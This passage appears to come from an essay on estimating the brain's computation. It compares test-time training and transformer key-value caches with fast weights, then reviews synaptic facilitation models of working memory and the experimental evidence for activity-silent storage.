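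Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, update the network's weights once every thousand tokens or so, because a separate update for every token is slow and can be unstable. They change only some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers. The network has direct access to the latest 8,000 tokens, and it retains earlier information mainly in the changed weights. With 3 billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, it predicted slightly better than a standard network that could look back at everything, and it ran 2.7 times faster. But it recalled details poorly. It found a pass-key hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard network.

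Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, rewrite weights that an ordinary language model already has, so developers need not train a new one from scratch. With their choice of error, the gradient step for each chunk of text becomes

W ← W + η V̂ᵀ Z

Z is the activity that enters these weights, and V̂ is a target computed from the tokens, including those that come next. The change in the weights is therefore a product of two signals, much as in Hebb's rule. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. The method can use larger chunks than earlier methods could, which lets the hardware do more work in parallel. After additional training, a model with 4 billion weights improved on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens of context.

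The fast weights in Chaudhary (2025), *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, are closer to short-term plasticity, since they start each sequence at zero and decay as it continues. In one version they follow a Hebbian rule of the same general form as the temporary connections in Del Gaudio and colleagues' model. The benefits were small and depended on the task. On one test with five possible answers, where guessing would give 20%, accuracy was 23.7% with Hebbian fast weights and 19.2% without any. On a task that required remembering five pairs of items, the network without fast weights did best, which suggests that a short task may not require weight changes even when the network can make them.

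### The stored keys and values of a transformer

Test-time training is unusual, but transformers, the networks behind most language models, also change a large store of numbers with every token. For each token, a transformer uses its trained weights to compute three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It adds the key and the value to two growing tables, K and V, and then computes

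yₜ = Vₜ softmax(Kₜᵀ qₜ)

The product Kₜᵀqₜ measures how well the current query matches each stored key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by its share. The trained weights stay fixed throughout. Engineers call the tables of stored keys and values a cache, and they don't describe filling it as training.

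Some transformers leave out the softmax, and in the simplest of these the order of multiplication makes no difference:

Vₜ (Kₜᵀ qₜ) = (Vₜ Kₜᵀ) qₜ

In the form Vₜ(Kₜᵀq), the network compares the query q with every stored key and looks up the matching values. In the form (VₜKₜᵀ)q, it multiplies the query by a single matrix of fast weights, which follows a Hebbian rule: each token adds the product of its value and its key. The outputs are identical, so whether the network has kept a record or changed its weights depends on where one puts the brackets.

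The brackets do affect the amount of computation. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, the left-hand method takes about 66 million FLOPs per new token to look back over 128,000 tokens. Updating and using the matrix takes about 66,000, however long the text is. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, point out that adding to the matrix in this way is also exactly a step of gradient descent on a simple objective. So a single addition can be a memory entry, a Hebbian change and a training step.

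The equivalence is exact only without the softmax. Even then, the weights that produce the keys and values do not change, so the network still has parameters in the ordinary sense. Only the store that changes as the network runs lacks a natural label, and facilitation and depression are much more like that store than like the fixed weights.

### Charging by phase

Engineers can measure the resources these networks use without deciding where computation ends and learning begins. They count each operation toward the phase in which it runs, regardless of what it changes. A transformer writes its keys and values during inference, so that counts as inference. Tandon and colleagues likewise include the gradient steps in the inference times they report. Forward passes run during training count as training, although they change no weights. This rule works because engineers know when training stopped.

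Because a brain is always in deployment, applying engineers' practice to a whole life would count every synaptic change as running computation, including long-term potentiation, along with the growth of new neurons. Nothing would be left to count as learning. Someone could equally say that a brain is always in training, so that everything counts as learning. Treating evolution as the training phase leads back to the first answer. In each case, the rule gives Carlsmith's total but no way to divide it. This doesn't affect his main question, since he needs only the total to answer it.

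The rule is more useful for a single task. Facilitation and depression take place during the five seconds of the phone call, so they count. But any early steps towards long-term potentiation in those seconds also count, even if they come too late to affect the call. An estimate based on this rule might therefore include work that the task does not need, so it is a poor match for the computation needed to run a network with fixed weights.

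### Does the change outlast the task?

Some artificial synapses do have a clean division. Liu and Grollier (2025), in *Two-State Dynamical Synapses as a Physical Substrate for Equilibrium Propagation*, give each synapse a volatile state w and a persistent state M. Equilibrium propagation is a training method in which a network settles twice, first with only its input fixed and then with its output nudged slightly towards the right answer. While the network settles, w follows the activity a of the two neurons that the synapse connects:

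dw/dt = −w + aᵢ aⱼ

The change in w between the two settled states then determines the change in M. w evolves during inference and is reset between examples, while M stays fixed during inference and carries over from one example to the next. On a standard handwritten-digit test, the network misclassified 2.01% of images, against 2.00% for the usual version of the method, so separating w from M did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

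This suggests a criterion for brains: a change is learning if it persists after the task and running computation if it does not. Facilitation is often easy to classify this way because it decays exponentially. With a time constant of 1.5 seconds, only 0.13% of it remains ten seconds after the last spike. A change in Benna and Fusi's chain has no such end point. While the trace declines as 1/√t, it has to become a hundred times older to shrink tenfold, so how much must remain to count as persisting is a matter of choice.

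The brain also lacks the reset between examples. Facilitation from the first syllable of a word can outlast the word, but it fades well before a long conversation ends. It counts as learning under the criterion if the task is to recognise the word, and as running computation if the task is to follow the conversation, although the synapse does the same thing in both cases. The criterion can't be applied until someone chooses the task, and people do not agree on where most of the brain's tasks begin and end.

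Even when the task is fixed, how long a variable persists can be a poor guide to whether the task requires it. Liu and Grollier describe two versions of their synapse. In the first, w contributes to the synapse's effective strength and so affects the output. In the second, w only helps to update M, and an engineer can switch it off when the network is not learning. Because w is equally short-lived in both versions, judging by persistence would class it as running computation in both, even though the second version can run without it.

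Lasting changes can cause the opposite mistake. *The brain as a blueprint* describes place fields formed by behavioral timescale plasticity as stable, so they count as learning under the criterion. But a mouse may use a new place field within the same session, and a running budget that left it out would be too small.

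## How a memory could be held in synapses

A person keeping track of a budget during a phone call might hold the running total through continued neural firing or through changes in synapses. A simulation of their brain in which synaptic strengths were fixed could complete the call if firing holds the total, but not if synaptic changes do.

### Memory as continued firing

The older account can work with fixed synapses. Neurons that represent the same item excite one another strongly, so once a brief input has set them firing, their own spikes keep them going after it ends. In the simplest version, the group's firing rate r settles at a value that satisfies

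r = φ(Jr + I)

where J is the strength of the connections within the group, I is the background input and φ converts total input into a firing rate. If J is large enough and φ is S-shaped, the equation has two stable solutions, one at a low rate and one at a high rate. A brief input moves the group from the low rate to the high one, and the high rate is the memory. Barak and Tsodyks (2007), in *Persistent Activity in Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses*, call such self-sustaining states attractors.

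Support for this account comes from tasks in which an animal sees a stimulus, waits, and then acts on what it saw. Some neurons, especially in the prefrontal cortex, keep firing during the wait, and which ones keep firing depends on the stimulus. According to *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity*, performance fails when something interrupts this firing.

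Firing while a memory is held may be less continuous than it looks. Experimenters usually average over many trials, so a neuron that fires in short bursts at different moments on each trial will appear to fire steadily (Taher, Torcini and Olmi, 2020, *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory*). Only a small minority of neurons fire steadily on single trials. Fiebig and Lansner (2017), in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, add that memories may survive pauses in the firing. The increase in firing is also small, generally under five spikes per second in a review they cite. Persistent activity is still possible, since a large population could carry a steady signal while its individual neurons fire irregularly.

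### Memory as facilitation

In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that facilitated synapses hold the memory. Their theory assumes that long-term learning has already linked the neurons that represent an item. The synapses among these neurons follow the Tsodyks–Markram equations, with U = 0.2, τF = 1.5 seconds and τD = 0.2 seconds.

The neurons that represent the item fire when it appears and fall silent when the input ends. As in the earlier worked example, their transmitter soon recovers while u stays high, so the synapses between these silent neurons are stronger than those within groups that did not fire.

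The facilitating synapse in that example has the same three constants, and the table follows it for longer after its burst of ten spikes.

| Time since the burst | Release by the next spike, compared with a rested synapse |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2% less |
| 0.5 seconds | 88% more |
| 1 second | 73% more |
| 2 seconds | 38% more |
| 3 seconds | 20% more |
| 5 seconds | 5% more |

An input that goes equally to all the network's neurons, and contains no information about the item, is enough to read the memory out. Rested groups barely respond. In the facilitated group, each spike has a larger effect on the other neurons, and they soon fire almost together in a brief burst called a population spike. The burst signals the item to other parts of the brain and raises u again, which renews the trace. Depletion then ends the burst.

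If the background input is strong enough, population spikes occur without a separate push. The theory therefore allows three ways of holding an item.

| Background input | Activity after the item has gone | What holds the item |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Little or none | Facilitated synapses, for about a second |
| Intermediate | A population spike at intervals | Facilitated synapses, which each population spike refreshes |
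| High | Continuous firing | Firing, which also keeps the synapses facilitated |

Facilitation without refreshing is too brief for the phone call, because only 5% of the extra release remains after five silent seconds. The number could last at the intermediate level, but a simulation with frozen synapses would lose it between one population spike and the next. Even memory held by continuous firing may depend on facilitation. In the simulations of *The neurodynamical basis of multi-item working memory capacity*, neurons held items by firing steadily, and facilitation let the network hold more items by strengthening only the groups that had received an input.

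The theory depends heavily on a long τF. *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans* traces the constants to measurements in ferrets and varies τF from 0.6 to 1.8 seconds and τD from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Memory was best with a long τF and a short τD. With a τF of 0.6 seconds, the synapse in the table would, a second after the burst, release 23% more than a rested one instead of 73% more.

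One attraction of the theory is that it needs fewer spikes. In *The neurodynamical basis of multi-item working memory capacity*, an item counts as held if its neurons fire at least 30 times per second, or 150 spikes per neuron over five seconds. Fiebig and Lansner's network, which also refreshes memories in bursts, averages 2.7 spikes per second for a single item, or about 14 in the same time. Spikes and their effects on receiving neurons account for about 80% of the brain's estimated energy use, so a tenfold reduction in spikes would matter. But this comparison is between two models, and real neurons add only a few spikes per second during a delay, so the real saving may be much smaller than the persistent-firing model implies.

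### Why about four items

If several groups of neurons have facilitated synapses, they can take turns firing. All of them excite a common pool of inhibitory neurons, so a population spike in one group briefly silences the rest. When the inhibition wears off, another group fires. The number of items that can be held this way depends on how long each group can go between population spikes.

Mi, Katkov and Tsodyks (2017), in *Synaptic Correlates of Working Memory Capacity*, estimated that limit from the synaptic equations. Suppose a population spike leaves u near 1 and x near 0. After t seconds of silence, the strength of the group's synapses is proportional to

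u(t) x(t) = [U + (1 − U) e^(−t/τF)] × [1 − e^(−t/τD)]

The second bracket grows as the transmitter recovers, and the first shrinks as facilitation fades. If τD is much shorter than τF, the product peaks at about

T = τD ln[ τF / (τD (1 − U)) ]

A group that has not fired by then keeps getting weaker, so T is roughly the longest workable cycle. Capacity is T divided by the time between one group's population spike and the next group's. According to *Segmentation algorithms and modeling of recurrent bursting events* (2024), that time depends on how long the population spike lasts, the inhibition it triggers and how fast the next group recovers. Stronger background input speeds up recovery, which increases capacity.

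*(Mi, et. al., 2017) STP for Working Memory Capacity*, a reimplementation for the brain-modelling library BrainPy, sets U to 0.3, τF to 1.5 seconds and τD to 0.3 seconds. The formula gives an approximate T of 0.59 seconds, enough for about four items if the population spikes are 150 milliseconds apart and about eight if they are 75 milliseconds apart. Finding the peak exactly gives 0.67 seconds. Doubling τD lengthens this to 1.04 seconds, while doubling τF lengthens it only to 0.84 seconds. Capacity therefore depends more on how fast synapses recover from depression than on how long facilitation lasts.

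Most people can hold about four items in working memory. In *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory*, Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks (2026) simulated a network of this kind that kept four of six items. Taher and colleagues built a more detailed version that held up to five. When they loaded six, all six lasted for about a second before one dropped out. When they loaded seven, only four remained.

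The agreement with the human limit is encouraging but not strong evidence. Taher and colleagues' version of the formula predicted between 3.6 and 4.8 items for their own network, but they report that the original formula overestimates capacity by a factor of two in the model of Mi and colleagues. Modellers can also adjust the spacing between population spikes by changing the strength of inhibition and background input. The human limit is also in dispute. *Changing concepts of working memory* (Ma, Husain and Bays, 2014) describes a rival view in which people spread a limited resource over everything they hold, so each memory becomes less precise as the number of items grows. A model that keeps some items and drops others does not obviously explain this gradual loss of precision.

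### Order and timing

Dialing a phone number requires remembering the order of its digits as well as the digits themselves. In the model of Mi and colleagues, the order soon disappears because the groups settle into a cycle in which all their population spikes are the same size. In *Synaptic Encoding of Time in Working Memory*, Mongillo and Tsodyks (2025) solved this by adding augmentation, the slower kind of strengthening.

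In their simulation, augmentation fades with a time constant of 20 seconds and grows slightly with each population spike. They presented three items, at 0, 1 and 3 seconds, and the groups then took turns firing. Hardly any augmentation faded between turns, so it accumulated, and the first item's synapses stayed the strongest because its group had fired the most times. The differences in synaptic strength recorded both the order of the items and roughly how far apart in time they were presented.

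A second network, with one group for each item, could replay the sequence at close to its original speed. Its background input rose until the strongest signal from the memory network could activate a group. The other groups followed as their own signals reached the same level. For a faster replay, Mongillo and Tsodyks reduced the background input to the memory network for three seconds, which stopped the population spikes and let facilitation fade. When they raised the input again, the groups fired in order within about 250 milliseconds.

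The model needs both facilitation and augmentation. Augmentation builds up too slowly to capture an item that appears for a quarter of a second. Facilitation captures it at once but soon reaches a steady level, after which it can't be used to tell an early item from a late one. Augmentation also extends silent storage from about one second to about ten. With a time constant of 20 seconds, 78% of the augmentation would remain after a five-second silence, so the phone number could survive the delay without being refreshed.

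Grover and Heintschel describe the model as conceptual, since it is not based on particular neural recordings, but they predict from it that disrupting augmentation should impair memory for the order and timing of items while sparing memory for the items themselves. Shin and colleagues' knockdown of synaptotagmin 7 can't test this prediction, because it also abolished facilitation.

One of the paper's reviewers wanted to see the mechanism work in a noisy network of varied, spiking neurons, because the model describes each group of neurons only by its average firing rate. Mongillo and Tsodyks replied that many research groups had reproduced the 2008 mechanism with spiking neurons, and they expected augmentation to work in such networks too. They left the simulation for later and acknowledged its absence as a limitation.

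The same reviewer knew of no evidence for highly synchronised population spikes during memory delays. Recorded neurons usually fire irregularly and are only weakly synchronised. Mongillo and Tsodyks answered that a small group can fire together while the larger network looks irregular, and cited recent recordings in which information about an item came and went in short episodes. They added that augmentation could also record order if neurons fired continuously, as long as the rate was too low for augmentation to reach its maximum. Both reviewers were satisfied with the revised paper, but the spiking version is still the more serious gap, because the timing code relies on small differences in synaptic strength that variation between neurons could blur.

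Longer storage also complicates the explanation of the four-item limit. Mongillo and Tsodyks estimate that if each silent item needs refreshing only every ten seconds, and each refresh takes a tenth of a second, the network could store about 100 items. They suggest that people may store many more items than they can retrieve without a cue. In that case, the limit would come from how selectively the brain can control the background input to each group.

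### Grouping and binding

A phone number usually has more than four digits, so people split it into chunks of two or three. In Zhong and colleagues' model, a pause between items activates a separate group of "chunking" neurons, which inhibits the neurons representing the items just before the pause. Those neurons stop firing, but their synapses stay augmented. To retrieve the items, the network switches off the chunking neurons, and the neurons representing the items start firing again.

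Chunks can themselves form larger chunks. While retrieving one chunk, the network must also keep the unopened chunks active, and the total can't exceed the basic capacity C. The best arrangement is to divide by two at every level, which gives a maximum of

M = 2^(C − 1)

With C = 4, that is eight items. When the network opens a pair of items at the lowest level, it holds four things: those two items, the neighbouring chunk and the other large chunk.

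In its published assessment of the paper, eLife called this derivation solid but the evidence for robustness and biological grounding incomplete. One difficulty is explaining how a chunking group comes to inhibit the right items. Zhong and colleagues assume that outside control strengthens the necessary synapses within a fraction of a second. They also tried a delayed Hebbian rule, which worked but needed fine-tuning. Facilitation and augmentation alone can't specify which items belong to which chunk, because both depend only on the sending neuron.

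The same problem arises whenever someone must remember a new combination. Suppose a person sees a red square and a blue circle. Facilitation can mark red, blue, square and circle as recent, but the marks would be the same if the square had been blue and the circle red. As Fiebig and Lansner point out, a presynaptic change strengthens all of an active neuron's outgoing synapses, so it can only bring back groups that earlier learning formed.

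Their own model forms the groups during the task. It has 5,760 pyramidal cells, and the weight of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

wᵢⱼ = g log[ Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) ]

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are running estimates of how active each neuron has recently been, Pᵢⱼ is a running estimate of how much they have been active together, and g sets the scale. The estimates fade with a time constant of five seconds. If the neurons are each active a tenth of the time, independently, Pᵢⱼ is 0.01 and the weight is zero. If they are always active together, Pᵢⱼ is 0.1 and the connection becomes excitatory. If they are active together less often than chance, it becomes inhibitory. The synapses also depress but do not facilitate.

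In one simulation, Fiebig and Lansner stimulated an arbitrary set of neurons for one second. The neurons fell silent, then about a second later began to reactivate in bursts that lasted roughly 120 milliseconds and came about a second apart. The network had acquired a new attractor. Fiebig and Lansner then gave it 12 patterns, one every two seconds, to represent a list of words. It recalled five to eight of them and, like people, did best with the beginning and end of the list. It recalled words from the middle only 20–30% of the time without a cue, but about 80% of the time when given half of the pattern.

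Fiebig, Herman and Lansner (2020), in *An Indexing Theory for Working Memory Based on Fast Hebbian Plasticity*, apply the idea to memories in different brain areas. A simulated prefrontal cortex links two long-term memories that appear together, so a cue for one brings back the other. Remembering the red square requires this kind of link, which facilitation can't provide unless some neurons already represent the combination.

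The main doubt is whether real Hebbian changes are fast and brief enough. Fiebig and Lansner cite an experiment in which a single short burst strengthened synapses in this way, but the faster part of the effect faded with a time constant of 1.6 minutes, about 19 times longer than in their model, and the slower part had a time constant of 19 minutes. Fiebig and Lansner argue that such changes fade with use more than with time, and one study found that they can last six hours if the synapse is hardly used. Old phone numbers might then linger and interfere with new ones. Mongillo and Tsodyks argued in an early version of their 2025 paper that associative changes take too long to explain memory over a few seconds, but they removed the passage after a reviewer mentioned behavioral timescale plasticity.

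Fiebig and Lansner's mechanism looks much more like learning than facilitation does. In the 2008 theory, u and x change while the weight w keeps the value that earlier learning gave it. In theirs, w changes according to the activity of both neurons, and the network can then recall something it could not recall before. These changes in w differ from the usual picture of long-term learning only in their five-second lifetime, but the network can't do the task without them.

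Simulating the Hebbian version also requires storing more variables. The facilitation theory needs one u and one x per axon, or 11,520 variables for 5,760 neurons. Fiebig and Lansner's network has 13.3 million plastic connections, and a program must store a separate Pᵢⱼ for each connection, rather than one per axon, because its value depends on a particular pair of neurons.

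## What experiments show about synaptic working memory

If neurons hold a memory by firing, a recording of enough of them should contain information about the memory throughout the delay. That information may disappear from the recording until new input makes the neurons fire if altered synapses hold the memory instead. Stokes (2015), in *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex*, argued that working memory uses hidden states of this kind.

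To look for a memory in brain signals, researchers train a program called a decoder on many trials in which they know what the person or animal was remembering. If the decoder then identifies the item in new trials more often than chance, the signals contain information about it. If the decoder fails, the memory may be silent or the signal may be too weak to detect, and much of the dispute is about which explanation is right.

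### Reviving an unattended item

Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, gave people two items to remember in each trial, drawn from two of three categories (words, faces and directions of motion). A cue showed which item would be tested first. Before another test, a second cue could indicate either item, so people had to keep remembering the uncued one. When a decoder was applied to brain scans, its evidence for the uncued item fell to the level for the category that had not appeared in the trial. Yet people remembered the item accurately when the second cue indicated it.

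The team then tried to bring the item back with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a coil beside the head to briefly excite the cortex beneath it. They delivered one pulse two to three seconds after the first cue and recorded the electroencephalogram (EEG), the voltages that brain activity produces at the scalp. Over 18 sessions and 2,952 trials, the decoder could briefly detect the uncued item again after the pulse. The data were 3.6 times as likely if the effect was real as if it was not, which is modest support. With a different group of people and 1,152 trials, the ratio was 9.8. A pulse no longer brought the uncued item back once the later cue had made it irrelevant.

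The decoder identified only the item's category, so the pulse might have revived a general readiness for faces, for example, rather than the memory of one face. Rose and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment in which the test sometimes showed the uncued item, which people were supposed to reject. People wrongly accepted it more often after a pulse, but only while the item might still be needed. This suggests that the pulse affected the memory of the specific item.

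Fulvio and Postle (2020), in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, point out a flaw in the original design. The item became irrelevant late in the trial, so a trace that fades with time could also explain why the later pulse had no effect. They conclude that control over what to remember, not the passage of time, determines an item's status.

*Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2017) used a flash of light instead of a magnetic pulse. Thirty people memorised the angles of two striped patterns, and a cue then showed which one to keep. About a second after the cue, a bright image with no useful information appeared for a tenth of a second. The EEG response to this flash contained information about the angle people were keeping, but not about the one they could forget.

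In another experiment, 19 people had to remember two angles and knew which would be tested first. The angle to be tested second soon could not be decoded, but it became decodable again between 172 and 306 milliseconds after the flash. People remembered the attended angle more accurately in trials where the flash response contained more information about it. Wolff and colleagues compare the method to sonar because the flash is always the same, so differences in the echo must come from differences in the state of the network.

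### Silent or just faint?

The psychologists Sebastian Schneegans and Paul Bays have argued that activity too weak for a decoder to detect could explain the apparent silence. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, found signs of such activity in Wolff and colleagues' data. A decoder could identify the unattended angle during the delay, before any flash, from alpha power, the strength of brain rhythms that cycle 8 to 12 times per second.

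The raw voltages gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When Barbosa and colleagues pooled all the trials, decoding of the unattended angle fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). In the sessions where decoding had worked best early in the delay, the unattended angle remained decodable right up to the flash, while the angle people were free to forget did not. A graph in the original paper seemed to show that the flash worked only in those sessions, but a 2022 *Correction* removed it because the team's adjustment of the voltages made it uninterpretable.

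If the memory was active all along, the flash may not have reactivated it. Barbosa and colleagues suggest that the flash made responses more uniform from trial to trial, which made an existing signal easier to detect, or that it strengthened firing that was already under way. They compared the EEG data with a simulation of silent storage, in which an input reactivates the memory in only some trials and so makes responses more variable. The real EEG became more variable after the magnetic pulse, as in the simulation, but less variable after the flash. Small differences in the position of the coil could also explain the increase after the pulse. The reanalysis therefore weakens the evidence from flashes much more than the evidence from magnetic pulses.

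Facilitation also doesn't easily explain why a flash reveals nothing about a discarded item. In Wolff and colleagues' first experiment, the flash came 1.9 seconds after both patterns had disappeared. With the constants of the 2008 theory, the synapses of a group that had been silent throughout would still release about 40% more transmitter than rested ones, and a cue can't remove the leftover calcium from their terminals. Perhaps bursts of firing refresh only the item that still matters, leaving the other with a weaker trace, but those bursts are activity that a sensitive enough decoder should detect.

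### Alpha rhythms and longer delays

Weng, Borst and Akyürek (2026), in *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, tested whether alpha power carries every item in memory. Their 28 participants memorised two angles in each of 1,728 trials and knew which one they would need first. The delay before the first flash lasted one or three seconds. If alpha rhythms maintain memories in general, both angles should stay decodable from those rhythms throughout.

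In the three-second delay, a decoder could identify the prioritised angle from alpha power between 0.4 and 3.2 seconds, but the postponed angle only until 1.7 seconds. People still judged the postponed angle correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% after the one-second delay. Weng and colleagues conclude that alpha rhythms reflect attention, and that postponed items move into a quiet state that may depend on synapses.

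The evidence that the postponed angle was stored silently is weak. The data from the last 0.6 seconds of the long delay were only 1.7 times as likely if alpha power contained no information about the angle as if it did. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other activity that EEG can't detect might have carried the angle.

The flash results are inconclusive too. A flash briefly revealed the postponed angle after one second, when alpha power still contained it, but not after three seconds, when alpha power no longer did. Barbosa and colleagues' account, in which a flash can only improve an existing signal, predicts this pattern. Weng and colleagues reply that the effect on postponed items is small even after short delays, so its absence after a longer one is weak evidence.

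Facilitation alone is unlikely to have held the postponed angle. Nearly four seconds passed between the last pattern and the first test, and until then people had little reason to attend to that angle. With the 2008 constants, only about 11% of the extra release would remain after that long without firing. Yet the longer delay lowered accuracy by just over one percentage point. Augmentation lasts long enough, and so would facilitation if occasional bursts of firing refreshed it.

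### Long-term memory as the store

Some psychologists think unattended items are held in long-term memory, in an "activated" state that makes them easy to retrieve, rather than in neural firing or facilitated synapses. In one version of this view, people deliberately move items there to free their attention for something else. If so, working memory might need lasting synaptic changes even for a task of a few seconds.

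The letter experiments by Pougeon and colleagues count against activated long-term memory as a general explanation. The digit task took up nearly all of the students' attention, which should have pushed the letters into activated long-term memory. But the students forgot most of the letters within seconds, which should not happen with a long-term store.

Pougeon and colleagues favour a temporary synaptic store, but they note that their results are also close to the predictions of older psychological models. In those models, a small buffer loses its contents unless the person keeps rehearsing them, and items are occasionally copied into long-term memory. Such a buffer could consist of firing neurons just as easily as facilitated synapses. The experiments therefore constrain how much long-term memory contributes, but they do not identify the physical basis of the rest.

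### Traces of the previous trial

Researchers can more easily establish that neurons have stopped representing a memory in their firing when the task no longer requires that memory. When people or monkeys report a remembered location, their answers shift slightly towards the location they had to remember in the previous trial, an effect called serial dependence. Something must carry the old location across the gap between trials, although the firing that represented it has stopped.

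João Barbosa led a 2020 study of monkeys and humans that looked for that carrier. Barbosa and colleagues later wrote that a decoder could not recover the previous trial's location between trials, but neurons that had helped store it fired more in synchrony afterwards. This suggests a temporary change in how strongly the neurons affected one another. The decoder still could not recover the location when the analysis included only sessions with good decoding, so poor data are a less likely explanation here than in the flash experiments. Magnetic pulses between trials also changed how much the previous trial affected people's answers, which suggests that stimulation can revive a trace of it.

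In *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation*, Benozzo, Ferrucci and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence in the prefrontal cortex of two macaques. The monkeys saw two shapes in succession and chose the one that had been further from the centre of the screen. Their judgement of a new shape's distance shifted towards the distance of the last shape in the previous trial.

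A decoder trained to read the new distance worked best on trials with a similar previous distance, so the previous distance had already altered how neurons represented the new shape. This effect was strongest early in the presentation, when a decoder could not find the previous distance itself. Shortly afterwards, the previous distance reappeared in the firing. Benozzo and colleagues stress that the neurons were still firing throughout, and that "silent" refers only to the missing information.

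Other work also suggests separate roles for firing and synaptic plasticity. *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands* describes three macaques that had to remember a location for 1.5 to 3 seconds. Their reports grew less precise with longer delays, which is consistent with a memory held in firing that slowly drifts. In models based on earlier recordings, the bias toward the previous trial's location comes from synaptic plasticity instead.

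These results are the best evidence that something outlasts the firing, but they concern information the animal no longer needs. In a laboratory task where each trial is independent of the last, a trace that biases the next answer is a side effect, and a simulated monkey without it might do slightly better. The trace may still be useful in ordinary life, where one moment resembles the next and a bias towards the recent past can compensate for noisy perception.

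### Firing through the delay

The case for persistent activity starts from recordings in the prefrontal cortex of macaques. According to *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*, an American and a Japanese laboratory had both begun making such recordings during memory tasks by 1971, and found neurons that kept firing above their usual rate through the delay. Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic later showed that each such neuron typically fired for only one or two of the possible locations, and kept firing for the whole delay, whether it lasted three seconds or six.

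This firing also predicts mistakes. *Plasticity of Persistent Activity and Its Constraints* reviews evidence that monkeys err more often when a neuron fires less than usual for its preferred location. In tasks that vary the difficulty of the memory, performance rises almost linearly with the amount of persistent firing. When a monkey's eyes land slightly to one side of the remembered spot, the activity of prefrontal neurons has often drifted to the same side. This close match suggests that the firing is involved in the memory, but the correlation can't rule out a role for synapses, because weaker facilitation could cause both the weaker firing and the error.

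Sceptics reply that the persistence might be an illusion created by averaging over trials. Checking this requires recording many neurons at once and looking at single trials. Christos Constantinidis's laboratory did this in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* (Mozumder, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Two macaques remembered for three seconds which of eight locations had lit up, then looked at it, and were right about 90% of the time. Over 13 sessions, the laboratory used thin probes with many contacts to record 2,297 individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex.

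In one example trial, 253 recorded units (single neurons and small clusters that the probe couldn't separate) together fired more than they had before the stimulus in 57 of the delay's 60 time bins. Hardly any unit did so alone. For a location that the same recording site did not prefer, only one bin passed the threshold for increased firing. An experimenter who tested only that location might have concluded that persistent activity didn't exist.

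Mozumder and colleagues also searched for moments when all the neurons that preferred a location fell silent together. Normally, the longest gap between spikes in a group gets shorter as the group fires faster. Shared silences would weaken this relationship, because they would set the longest gap however fast the neurons fired at other times. The method detected artificial silences of a tenth of a second in simulated data. In the 58 groups of real neurons, the relationship was stronger than in shuffled data. The neurons seemed to take turns firing, covering the delay more evenly than expected by chance.

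This poses a problem for the version of the 2008 theory in which population spikes separated by silence keep refreshing a memory. It leaves open whether facilitation helps sustain the firing.

Mozumder and colleagues found that firing can continue while the information in it fades. In seven further sessions, they recorded from the prefrontal and parietal cortex simultaneously and identified "off states", periods when a decoder could barely tell the remembered location from the opposite one. During prefrontal off states, the difference between a neuron's response to its preferred location and its baseline shrank by 78% in the prefrontal cortex and by 30% in the parietal cortex, so the lapses were partly shared between these distant areas.

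Off states were also related to whether the monkeys answered correctly. On correct trials, prefrontal off states were less common for the location that a site represented best than for the one it represented worst, and this pattern reversed when the monkeys made mistakes. The animals usually remembered the location despite the lapses, so something preserved the memory during them, possibly the weak signal that remained, neurons elsewhere, or synapses. Mozumder and colleagues accept that short-term plasticity may help maintain memory when firing subsides, though less effectively than persistent firing does.

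### What trained networks do

Researchers can read every synapse in a simulated network, which they can't do with recordings. Masse and colleagues (2019) trained networks that had both firing units and synapses with short-term plasticity, and training determined which of them held the memory. According to *Adaptation supports short-term memory in a visual change detection task*, the networks were more likely to use persistent activity when they had to manipulate the information than when they only had to keep it.

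This is because facilitated synapses affect nothing until spikes arrive, so a network can't transform the information they hold without firing. A person who only has to repeat a phone number might store it with almost no firing, but adding its digits would require more.

Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, compared such networks with the brain of one macaque. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they recorded from 256 electrodes in the monkey's prefrontal cortex while it remembered an object for one to four seconds and then picked it out from several others. In half the trials, a distracting object appeared midway. The monkey chose correctly about 99% of the time, yet the accuracy of decoding the object from its prefrontal firing fell towards chance within about a second.

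The team trained roughly 2,000 networks on the same task, some with synapses that stayed fixed after training and others with synapses that changed within each trial. For each network, they measured how closely the rise and fall of information in its firing matched that in the monkey's. The networks with short-term plasticity matched better. Information about the object almost disappeared from their firing during the delay but stayed in their synapses, while the fixed networks kept it in their firing throughout.

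Networks with plasticity also kept working after the researchers removed up to half of their synapses, whereas the fixed networks deteriorated badly after losing 10 to 20%. The fixed networks were more robust to random noise in their activity.

The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than that. It used one monkey, and the object may have remained in the firing of brain areas that the electrodes didn't reach. The measure also favoured plasticity somewhat. Information faded from the monkey's recorded firing, and a network can reproduce that fading and still remember the object only if it stores the memory in something other than firing. The networks that matched best also used a rule other than facilitation, in which a synapse changed according to the activity of both its neurons and weakened when the two were too active together.

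It matters more for estimates of computing power that the fixed networks could do the task at all. Short-term plasticity was one of several solutions, so the monkey's brain may use it even if the task doesn't require it.

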